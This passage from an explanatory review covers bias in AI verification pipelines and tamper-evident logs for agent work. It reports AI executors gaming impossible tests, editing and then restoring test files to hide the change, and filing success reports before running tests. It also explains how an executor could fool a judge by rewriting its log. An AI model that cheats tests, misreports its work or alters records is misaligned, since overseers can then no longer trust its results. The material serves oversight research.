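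Dror explains the danger with the Swiss cheese model from accident research. Each check in a system is like a slice of cheese with holes in different places, so an error gets through only if the holes line up. Giving every examiner the same story makes the holes line up. An Oregon court applied similar reasoning in April 2024, when it barred prosecutors from presenting evidence that a second firearms examiner had verified the first one's conclusions. The second examiner had known those conclusions before starting.

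*Cascading Bias of Initial Exposure to Information at the Crime Scene* (Nakhaeizadeh, Morgan and colleagues, 2018) tested whether information from a scene affects later analysis. Some of the 38 participants dug up a cast of a male skeleton in women's or gender-neutral clothing, then judged its sex from the bones. A control group saw the bones without clothing. Only one participant who had seen women's clothing said the skeleton was male. Clothing is a reasonable clue to a dead person's sex, but an analysis of the bones is supposed to provide separate evidence, and in this group it mostly followed the clothing.

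Prior information may change what people collect, but this is less certain. In *The Forensic Confirmation Bias* (2019), 58 crime scene investigators and 36 students examined an ambiguous mock scene, and those whose briefing pointed to murder secured the most traces. In an earlier experiment, *Forensic expectations* (2016), prior information changed how participants interpreted the scene, but they secured roughly the same traces. *Decision-making at the crime scene* (Udo, van der Kemp and de Poot, 2026), a review of 32 studies, notes that a later experiment with different briefings did not reproduce the difference in the number of traces. It also reports that neither training about bias nor an explicit warning stopped prior information from influencing students.

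Dror recommends compartmentalization, which means giving each person only the information their job requires. For instance, someone who collects fingerprints at a scene should not compare them in the laboratory. This keeps the collector's knowledge from biasing the comparison, but it cannot recover a print that the collector never lifted.

### An AI pipeline for flagging Bitcoin transactions

Chaughule, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Who Makes the Decision?*, studied this problem in an AI system that looks for illicit cryptocurrency transactions. The system has six main parts:

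1. A risk detector gives each transaction a score, and another model scores the wallets (accounts) linked to it.
2. An investigating agent, which can see the scores, gathers evidence about the transaction and its neighbors.
3. A document retriever looks for relevant clauses in six regulatory documents.
4. A judge, the small open model Llama 3.1 8B, reads the evidence, the clauses and the transaction's score, then decides whether to flag the transaction.
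5. A citation check removes citations that do not match the retrieved text, and cancels a flag if the cited clauses do not support it.
6. A fixed override rule flags the transaction anyway if any linked wallet scores at least 0.90.

An analyst who receives a flagged transaction also receives a written justification that cites regulations. The researchers wanted to know whether the judge had actually weighed the evidence and made the decision, as a reader would naturally assume.

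### Changing only the risk score

They first tested the judge alone. They kept the evidence identical to the last byte, showed the judge a risk score of either 0.10 or 0.90, and compared its verdicts:

score effect = share of runs flagged at 0.90 − share of runs flagged at 0.10

Suppose a judge reads the same evidence five times with each of two scores. If it flags the transaction in one run with a score of 0.10 and in four runs with a score of 0.90, the score effect is 80% − 20% = 60 percentage points. The researchers averaged this effect over all cases. An average of 100 percentage points means that the score alone determines the verdict.

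The formula measures the net change, so changes in opposite directions can cancel out, as they nearly did for one model in Shahriar and colleagues' test of code reviewers. Developers who use the test should therefore count changes in each direction separately.

The developer also needs to repeat the test with identical inputs to measure how often the output changes anyway. In a smaller audit, Chaughule and colleagues examined RiskTagger, a published system in which a language model grades how suspicious Ethereum addresses are. Rerunning identical inputs changed the grade for 21 of 40 addresses, the same number that changed when high-risk tags were added to the input.

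The main test used four models and 76 sets of evidence. Twenty-eight were cases the researchers wrote in plain language, in pairs that differed only in the facts that made one case a violation and the other compliant. Another 24 were real Bitcoin transactions from a dataset whose features are numbers with no stated meaning. The remaining 24 were simple cases based on an invented policy. The table shows the score effect, in percentage points, for the written cases and the real transactions.

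| Judge | Written cases, deployed prompt | Written cases, neutral prompt | Bitcoin, deployed prompt | Bitcoin, neutral prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 96 | 48 | 100 | 57 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 15 | 5 | 100 | 100 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 86 | 9 | 100 | 13 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 42 | 10 | 100 | 0 |

The deployed judge, Llama 3.1 8B, followed the score on nearly every case, partly because its prompt instructed it to match its verdict to a risk level derived from the score. When the neutral prompt called the score an uncertain estimate, the score's effect on the same model fell by about half. Qwen2.5 14B never flagged a Bitcoin transaction with that prompt, so its zero effect is not evidence that it judged independently of the score.

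Following the score is sensible when the evidence is unexplained numbers and the detector is fairly accurate. It is harder to defend when the evidence is readable and contradicts the score. The researchers tested this by giving written violations a score of 0.10 and compliant cases 0.90. The deployed judge followed the wrong score in 96% of calls, compared with 42% for Qwen2.5 14B and 16% for Llama 3.1 70B. Using a more capable judge therefore helped a lot, but only when the evidence was readable.

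### What remained after the score was hidden

Removing the score from the judge's prompt may not repair its judgment. Chaughule and colleagues tried this on 120 transactions, using evidence that the investigating agent had already gathered. The judge, Llama 3.1 8B, then flagged every transaction, legitimate or not. It had apparently relied on the score to tell cases apart. Counting only missed illicit transactions would have hidden this failure, because the judge missed none.

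Qwen2.5 14B's verdicts are more informative because it did not flag everything. For legitimate transactions, it flagged 72% of its samples when the score was high and 37% when the score was low. It could not see the scores, and the transactions' true status could not explain the difference because all of them were legitimate.

The researchers then checked whether the evidence still revealed the score. They used 14 structural features of each set of evidence to predict whether the hidden score was high or low. The most useful features were the number of wallet lookups, the number of tool errors and whether the agent had reached its step limit. The predictions had an AUROC of 0.80, where 0.5 is chance, and this fell to 0.49 when the researchers shuffled the labels. So a reader could partly infer how suspicious a transaction had looked from how the agent had searched.

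Chaughule and colleagues attribute this to the investigating agent having seen the score. That is plausible, but they do not report testing an agent that had not seen the score on the same transactions. High-scoring transactions might have more linked wallets and need more lookups whoever investigates them, so some of the 0.80 could reflect real differences between the transactions.

Their test of the document retriever is more direct evidence that a score can limit what the judge sees. The pipeline built its search queries partly from the risk score. On the written cases, these queries found 14% of the case-specific clauses, while queries built from the facts found 52%. The pipeline's queries also returned the same clauses for a violation and for its compliant twin. Hiding the score from the judge after the search does not recover the clauses that the search missed.

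The citation check did not make up for this weakness. In a separate test with the score hidden, the researchers replaced the clauses in each written case with clauses that did not apply. The deployed judge still flagged 90% of the violations, compared with 100% when it had the right clauses. In 50 of its 123 flags, it quoted an inapplicable clause word for word. All these quotations passed the text-matching part of the check because the words were in the documents.

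### Which component made the decision?

A judge that follows the score could still have little effect on the pipeline's final decision. To measure each component's influence, Chaughule and colleagues calculated the result with the judge, the citation check and the override rule switched on or off in every combination. They defined "off" in advance: the judge gives no verdict, the check lets every flag through, and the rule never flags anything. Each component's credit is its Shapley value, which is the change in the probability of a flag when that component is switched on, averaged over every order of switching on the components.

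For example, the judge may flag a transaction that the citation check clears and the override rule ignores. If the judge is switched on before the check, the judge adds a flag (+1) and the check removes it (−1). If the check is switched on first, neither component changes the result. Averaged over the two orders, the judge's credit is +½ and the check's is −½. These add to zero, which is correct because the full pipeline does not flag the transaction.

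Across the 120 transactions, the pipeline flagged a case with an average probability of 0.587. The override rule's credit was 0.554, the judge's was 0.119 and the citation check's was −0.087. The override's share was therefore:

0.554 / 0.587 = 94%

The judge's share was about 20%, not the other 6%, and the citation check offset most of it with a share of about −15%. All the judge's credit came from false alarms on legitimate transactions, most of which the check then canceled.

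The override rule's high share of the credit does not mean it was usually right. Forty of the 120 cases were linked to wallets labeled illicit, and the override received all the credit for the flags in that group. But only eight of those 40 transactions were illicit themselves, and the rule flagged four of the eight. On a separate set of transactions from a later period, the full pipeline flagged 12 of 26 illicit transactions and 18 of 48 legitimate ones, and all of those flags came from the override.

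Someone who looked only at the pipeline's final output would have missed the judge's bias. When the researchers raised the score shown to the judge, Llama 3.1 8B, from 0.1 to 0.9, it went from flagging nothing to flagging everything. But the final flag rate moved by less than four percentage points, because the citation check rejected almost all the judge's flags and the override settled most of the rest. If a developer later loosened the check, the judge's bias would start to affect decisions.

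A component can also appear unimportant because it is broken. In the first runs, the judge seemed to contribute nothing. The researchers traced this to a server setting that cut off long prompts. When they reproduced the fault with a limit of about 4,000 tokens, the judge returned no verdict in 70% of cases. With the full prompt, it returned one every time.

The same team found a similar division between deciding and explaining in OCR-APT, a published system for detecting cyberattacks. A detector selects suspicious groups of events from computer logs, and a language model writes a report on each. The researchers gave the model 26 groups, 18 of them harmless, and it reported all 26 as attacks. The report explains the detector's choice but does not check it. The researchers used a small Llama model instead of the developers' model, so the original system might do better.

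The 94% figure compares the override with the judge and the citation check, but does not measure how much the choice of evidence affected any of them. The researchers gathered the evidence once and kept it fixed, so the investigating agent could not earn credit. The audit also used small, old models, and eight illicit transactions are too few to show whether a blinded judge can recognize them. Qwen2.5 14B flagged 75% of its samples for those eight and 62% for the legitimate transactions in the same group, a difference that was not statistically significant.

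### Do newer models search and judge more independently?

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (Xiao and Yu, 2026) tested whether a wrong suggestion changes what newer models search for. An agent had to answer a question by searching a small collection of documents and opening them. The documents were about invented people and events, so the models could not answer from memory. In some runs, the user suggested a wrong answer and asked the agent to check it.

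With GPT-5.6 Luna, the wrong suggestion reduced the share of runs that retrieved any evidence for the right answer by 55.5 percentage points, and accuracy fell by 43.5 points. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the drops were 41 and 42 points. Xiao and Yu detected no effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Sonnet 5 or Opus 5. The search tool matched keywords, so an agent that typed the suggested name tended to get documents about that name. The same could happen in the billing case if an agent searched the company's rules for "short months" and never found the rule about keeping a customer's original billing day.

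Telling the agents to search for evidence against their leading hypothesis helped Luna and Sol, but not every model. MiniMax M2.5 became 10.5 points less accurate after this instruction even though it opened documents supporting the right answer more often, so a model may find the right evidence and still not use it well.

Brown, Pahwa and colleagues (2026) studied that later stage in *Grounded but Not Immune*. They gave judges the full record of an agent's work and tools for inspecting the environment, then added a false note saying that an expert had already reviewed the work and reached the opposite verdict. The note overturned up to 40% of the verdicts a judge had got right without it. In 67% of these reversals for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 75% for Opus 4.7, the judge investigated, stated the correct conclusion, then deferred to the note. These two percentages are approximate because a panel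 of three language models, including Opus 4.7 itself, classified the reversals.

These experiments suggest that rerunning the judgment is enough to remove bias only if the bias didn't affect the search for evidence. If a judge collected the right evidence and then deferred to a note, the developer can delete the note and run the judgment again in a fresh session. All the reversed verdicts had been correct without the note. But if an agent like Luna steered its search toward the wrong answer, a new judge who reads only its results will be missing the same documents, so someone has to search again.

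Brown and colleagues also tried warning the judge that earlier reviews might be unreliable. When shown a note that disputed its verdict, Sonnet 4.6 reversed 18% of its correct verdicts without the warning and 5% with it, but the share of wrong verdicts it corrected also fell, from 30% to 12%. They therefore argue that judges should learn to check earlier opinions rather than have them hidden. However, their note always contradicted the judge's original verdict, so it was right whenever that verdict was wrong, whereas an ordinary earlier review would often repeat the judge's mistake.

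There is less evidence that AI agents produce a bias snowball. In *Examining Agents' Bias Amplification versus Suppression in Multi-Agent Systems*, Wu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) secretly told agents to favor one gender when predicting which students would pass. They then measured how far the predicted failure rates shifted in that gender's favor. With Gemini 3, biasing three agents one at a time produced shifts that added up to 0.188, while biasing all three together produced a shift of 0.366. Wu and colleagues report similar patterns in other models. But for mathematics students, the joint shift was smaller than the sum of the separate shifts in three of the five models. With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the joint shift was 0.090 and the sum was 0.184. Biases can reinforce one another, but developers should not assume that they always do.

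### Who should gather the evidence

The safest arrangement is to withhold the executor's diagnosis from both whoever gathers the evidence and whoever judges it. In the billing case, the investigating agent would start with the clerk's request, the billing rules and the code. It would not receive the executor's explanation, a risk score or an earlier verdict. It would base its searches on the clerk's request, so that it looks for rules about billing dates in general and not just rules about February.

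A program can also collect a fixed minimum of evidence for every change, such as a year of invoice dates and the results of all the older tests. This leaves the agent less room to skip something that seems irrelevant. It also makes the evidence more uniform across cases, so its form reveals less about what the agent believed. The controlling program can leave out how many searches the agent made and how many tool errors it met, because the verifier does not usually need those details.

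Risk scores are still useful for deciding which changes deserve a second review. They should not determine how thoroughly the first agent investigates, because the amount of evidence would then reveal the score. Developers also need to check for less obvious ways a score or answer can reach an agent. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) points out that an earlier score can remain in a judge's input as a metadata tag on a revised document. In 17 of 154 investigations in the cryptocurrency audit, a tool returned information derived from the dataset's correct labels.

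A verifier that queries the sources itself, as SAURON does, does not depend on another agent's selection of evidence. But the executor's account can steer the verifier's searches, so the verifier should finish them before reading it. This applies LSU-E's principle to searching for evidence as well as interpreting it.

A developer can use past changes with known faults to measure how reading the executor's report affects the search for evidence. One agent gathers evidence after reading the report, and another gathers it without the report. The developer compares which tests and documents each agent collected, then gives each set to the same verifier in a separate fresh session. If the verifier finds more faults when using the evidence gathered without the report, the report has been narrowing the investigation.

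The executor's diagnosis may still contain a useful lead. Once the controlling program has saved the results of the uninformed search, another agent can read the diagnosis and follow it up. That agent should be able to add evidence but not remove any, so a mistaken diagnosis about February cannot lead it to delete the March result.

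## Do protected records catch what editable ones hide?

An agent that may add evidence but not remove it needs a log it cannot rewrite. If the executor in the billing case changes the March test and later restores it, only the trace can reveal the edit, provided the executor has not also altered the trace.

### How a tamper-evident record works

A tamper-evident record lets others detect changes to a log but does not prevent them. Append-only storage is the simplest protection. It accepts new entries and rejects requests to change or delete old ones, though anyone who controls the storage system may be able to override it.

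A hash chain goes further by putting the hash of each entry into the next one. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a system that authorizes and logs agents' tool calls, calculates each entry's hash this way:

hash(n) = H(hash(n − 1), n, content(n))

H is the hash function and n is the entry's number. With invented, shortened hashes, the billing log might look like this:

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | Own hash |
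|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Older tests run, March test fails | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | Expected date in March test changed from 31 to 28 March | 7c1e | a94b |
| 3 | Older tests run again, all pass | a94b | 3f08 |

If someone deletes entry 2, the numbering jumps from 1 to 3, and entry 3 still contains a94b, which no longer matches the entry before it. If someone changes "fails" to "passes" in entry 1, its hash no longer matches the 7c1e in entry 2. A checking program recalculates the chain from the start and reports the first break.

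Someone who controls the whole log can change an entry and recalculate every later hash. Deleting only entry 3 is easier, because the first two entries remain a valid chain. Another party who holds a copy of the latest hash, 3f08, can detect either change.

A digital signature adds a secret, the private key that a program uses to sign each log entry. Anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures, but someone who rewrites the log without the private key cannot produce valid ones. The protection therefore depends on who holds the private key, since an executor that held it could sign a false log.

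Schneier and Kelsey (1998), in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a log for a computer that an attacker might take over. After every entry, the computer derives a new secret key and destroys the old one, so an attacker who arrives later cannot forge earlier entries. The design cannot protect entries written after the takeover, because the attacker then controls what the computer writes. Schneier and Kelsey also point out that cryptography can only reveal deletions, and that preventing them takes something like a write-once disk or a paper printout.

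An untrusted log keeper can also show different histories to different people, each with valid hashes. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) therefore has auditors collect the hashes that the keeper publishes over time and check that they all belong to one history. The paper's tree of hashes makes this practical because proving that one event belongs to a log of 80 million takes about 3 KB, while an ordinary hash chain might need 800 MB.

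Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, grade the protection of an agent's record on four levels:

| Level | Protection | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Anyone with access can change entries undetected |
| 1 | Append-only | Nobody can delete or reorder entries, but no hashes link them |
| 2 | Hash-chained | Changing one entry breaks the links after it |
| 3 | Signed | An outsider can check the record without relying on the system that produced it |

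Unlike Biba's integrity levels, these levels describe only how well a record resists later changes. A late signature cannot show that nobody altered the record before it was signed.

### Catching executors that cheat

*Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026) tested what a protected record adds when executors cheat. Its programming tasks came from ImpossibleBench, which alters the visible tests so that no solution that follows the instructions can pass. In the billing case, an equivalent test would expect an invoice on 27 February when the clerk asked for the last day of the month. An executor that passes has cheated by definition, so nobody has to judge whether the pass was legitimate.

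Each executor worked in a sealed container with no network connection, while a program outside the container signed a record of every tool call. When the executor finished, the host computer copied its files and reran the tests on the copy, along with tests the executor had never seen. The host's operating system separately counted any attempts to use the network.

Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 39 of 180 impossible tasks, Opus 5.5 on 5 of 180 and Haiku 5.5 on 2 of 120. Including runs in which the prompt announced a review, there were 55 cheats. In all 55, the executor wrote code that gave the answer the faulty test required. Ghosh compared an AI judge with fixed rules that a program applied to the host's record.

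| Detector | Cheats caught, out of 55 | Honest runs flagged, out of 202 |
|---|---|---|
| AI judge, full record | 55 | 5 |
| AI judge, executor's final report only | 55 | 5 |
| AI judge, final report and list of changed files | 55 | 4 |
| Fixed rules over the host's record | 27 | 5 |

Ghosh had predicted that the host's record would expose cheats the judge missed, but the judge missed none. The most useful rule, which searched the solution for values copied from the tests, missed cheats that handled a trivial input such as zero or stretched a general rule to fit the faulty test. The judge could recognize these from the code or the executor's description of it.

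The judge did equally well from the final report because the executors disclosed their cheating in it. After each run, Ghosh asked the executor to tell the user what it had changed, why, and "anything they should know", and all 55 reports named the special case. Before Ghosh asked, Sonnet had disclosed none of its 47 cheats and Opus none of its 5, mostly because they had written no visible text. Haiku had disclosed two of its three.

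Asking for a report is therefore useful and takes little effort, but this experiment does not show that reports are dependable. The question invited disclosure, there was only one kind of cheat, and the judge was itself Sonnet 5.5. In the earlier study of agents that left required files unread, most of the incomplete runs ended in a misleading report.

A record of actions can also make an executor look worse than it was. In a pilot with a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, a rule based only on actions labeled nine runs as false claims of success because the executor had edited a test that no solution could satisfy. All nine reports had disclosed the edit.

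### What only the protected record showed

The signed record was rarely needed to catch the cheats, but it showed other things that the finished work did not. In three runs, Sonnet edited the impossible test so that it would pass, ran the tests and restored the file in its next tool call, so the final files looked untouched.

A later pilot of 40 runs produced two more examples. In one run, the operating system counted two network packets, probably because a routine command tried to check for updates. The packets did not appear in any transcript, and the AI judge missed them. In five other runs, the executor's first command wrote the code and a report that the tests had passed, before it had run any test. The tests then failed, and the executor later corrected its report in every case. None of the 40 final reports contained a false claim of success.

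The early reports also showed that fixed rules need testing. The checking program at first identified only one of the five, because it misread the results of some commands and some of the reports' wording. Ghosh found the others after correcting the program and rescoring the same records.

An ordinary log of tool calls would also have shown the test edits and early reports, as long as nobody had changed it. Protection matters when someone might change the log. Ghosh demonstrated that an executor can fool a judge by editing the record the judge reads, while a signed record keeps the evidence missing from the edited one. The demonstration used scripts as executors and simple keyword programs in place of AI judges, so it shows that the weakness exists but not how often models would exploit it.

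The 40-run pilot tested this with Sonnet, which could edit its own transcript. It never did. If Sonnet tampered in a share p of all such runs, the chance of seeing no tampering in 40 would be:

(1 − p)^40

This falls to 2.5% when p is 8.8%, the upper end of Ghosh's 95% confidence interval. The result is reassuring but limited, because Sonnet never opened the folder that held the transcript. A model that noticed the opportunity could behave differently.

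Telling the executor about the record had a larger effect than the record itself. On 60 impossible tasks, adding "This session is recorded" to the prompt cut Sonnet's cheats from 22 to 6. Adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass" instead, which mentions no observer, cut them to 1. The recording notice may have worked by reminding the model of a norm, and either sentence would work without cryptography. In a further test, Ghosh falsely told Sonnet that one of its tools was unrecorded. Sonnet cheated on four of the 60 tasks and never used that tool to write the cheat.

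### When the record was false from the start

A valid signature or hash chain shows that a record has not changed since it was sealed, but not that it was true. The harness, the software that runs an agent, normally passes messages between the model and its tools and writes the log. *Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) examined 16 agent frameworks and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three kept an append-only log that the harness itself wrote, and the other 13 kept nothing of the kind.

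Dai and colleagues then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs the harness left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it inserted a sentence that the model had never written, but the chain passed verification in all 28.

A harness can also lose evidence by accident. The widely used harness SWE-agent accepts only one tool call per reply. When a model sent several, SWE-agent rejected the reply and prompted the model to send a single call, but saved neither the reply nor the rejection. Its records were missing replies in 19 of 28 runs, either for this reason or for one other.

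Reading a record carefully is a poor substitute for comparing it with a second record. Dai and colleagues made one small change to each of 115 records. Claude Sonnet 5 identified 49% of the altered copies and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro identified 85% but wrongly flagged 42% of the originals. Panels of three people identified 37% of the altered copies, fewer than any of the models.

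The researchers' remedy was a second log outside the harness, which recorded all traffic with the model, the programs that ran and the files that changed. Anything missing from the harness's record was an omission, and anything that appeared only there was an invention or a rewrite. Using rules fixed before the runs began, this comparison found 64 of 66 alterations and raised no false alarms on 84 unaltered records. A log like this could also have shown whether a model had produced the findings in the run that Song excluded from *Cross-Context Review*.

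Whether a second log exposes a false result depends on where it records. In one experiment, the researchers changed failing test results to passes before they reached the model or the harness's record, so the log of model traffic contained the same false results. The log of running programs exposed all 11 because it recorded the test program's exit code, a number that signals success or failure. It did not record the program's full output, so it could not expose every false result of this kind. The study also covered only short runs, of at most seven minutes.

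### When something is missing

Suppose a developer wants to establish that the executor never opened customers' payment records, and a signed log from the executor's own software shows no such access. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) proves that the log cannot be enough. The executor may have obeyed, or it may have opened the records while its software left out the entry. The log would be identical and validly signed in both cases, so any rule based only on the log must give the same verdict. If that verdict is "obeyed", it is wrong in the second case.

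Proving a violation is easier than proving compliance, because one authentic entry showing that the executor opened a payment record is enough. Proof of compliance requires a source that would have captured any violation, such as an access log that the payment database itself writes. Zhao gives an example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments while the company's mail gateway lists four. The fourth email does not prove that the agent broke a rule, since a person could have sent it from the same account.

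A second record helps only if it contains the right details and covers every case. *ClaimReceipt* (Zhu and Chang, 2026) calls these requirements sufficiency and coverage, and tests them on AI agents that negotiated simulated hotel sales. Ordinary signed receipts could not settle any of the 12 claims in the test, such as how much profit a seller made, because the receipts left out information needed to recalculate the answers.

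To check coverage, Zhu and Chang signed a list of 30 expected transactions before the first one began. When they withheld the last receipt, the other 29 still formed a valid chain, so the verifier could detect the gap only by comparing the receipts with the list. It reported that coverage was inconclusive.

The billing program can use the same method. Before the tests start, the controlling program lists every older test and a year of invoice dates. If the March result is missing, the check is incomplete, even if every result in the log is a valid pass. Besides the word "passed", each result should include the joining date, the expected and actual invoice dates, and the hash of the function, so that another program can repeat the calculation.

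When the executor calls an outside service, that service can act as the second writer. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that each service sign a receipt for every call it receives, encrypt the receipt so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public tamper-evident log. Neither the executor nor the company running it can forge the service's signature.

These receipts would not show the executor editing a local test file, because an action that involves no outside service leaves no receipt. A service could collude with the company running the agent, and the log's operator could return only some of the matching receipts. Services also have little reason to take part, and Figuera puts adoption in 2026 at zero.

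### When protection is worth its cost

Keeping protected records usually takes little computing time. Nian and colleagues report a median of 8.3 milliseconds to check a tool call against a policy and log it with a signature and hash chain, while a model typically takes between 1 and 30 seconds to respond. *Soei* (2026) describes a prototype that keeps tamper-evident records of coding sessions. In 45 real sessions, more than half of the to-do items that agents had completed by editing code had no proof, so even a basic record would help many developers.

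| System | Addition | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nian and colleagues | Policy check and signed log entry | 8.3 ms per tool call |
| Figuera | Receipt signed by the service | 0.45 ms of processing, before sending it to a public log |
| Zhu and Chang | Receipt tied to a list made in advance | 0.021% of the model's running time and 9.9 KB per transaction |
| Dai and colleagues | Second log outside the harness | At least 1.08 times the size of the original records, and 2.78 times as stored |
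| *Soei* | Record of coding sessions | About 20% of the raw log's size |

The larger drawbacks are privacy and administration. *Soei* found that raw agent logs routinely contain passwords and other credentials, and a complete trace of the billing work might contain customers' details. Developers can remove this material before storing the log. *aiAuthZ* can also erase the contents of old entries while keeping their hashes, so the chain can still be verified. Someone independent of the executor must also hold the keys, which is easy to neglect. In Zhu and Chang's prototype, one operator held all of them.

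Moving the log out of the executor's reach should come first. In Ghosh's demonstration, an unsigned log outside the container revealed everything the signed one did. Signatures are worth adding when someone might alter the log later, or when an outsider has to check it. For example, a developer may need to answer a customer's complaint months after the change went live, when the original files no longer exist.

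Protecting records is also worthwhile when the verdict depends on how the executor worked, or when the verdict serves as a training reward, since the model can then earn reward by exploiting weak evidence. It adds little for questions that a fresh test can answer, such as whether the March invoice date is right.

Article 12 of the EU AI Act will require high-risk AI systems to support automatic logging, from December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for others. As Zhao notes, the article does not specify which records would settle a particular claim, so a developer could comply and still be unable to show that the executor left the payment records alone.

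Someone or something still has to interpret a protected record, and Ghosh's results favor using both fixed rules and an AI judge. In the 40-run pilot, the judge caught the one cheat, which the rules missed, and the rules caught the network attempt that the judge missed. Rules are good at checking exact facts, such as whether a file changed, what order events happened in, and whether an expected result is missing. A judge is better at recognizing code that exists only to satisfy one test.

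In the billing case, a rule would flag that the March test was edited before the successful run and restored afterwards. The judge would then read the signed entries and the new function, and decide whether the executor had corrected an outdated test or hidden a failure. The rule's finding should go into the log before the judge starts, so the developer still sees the edit if the judge accepts a bad excuse for it.
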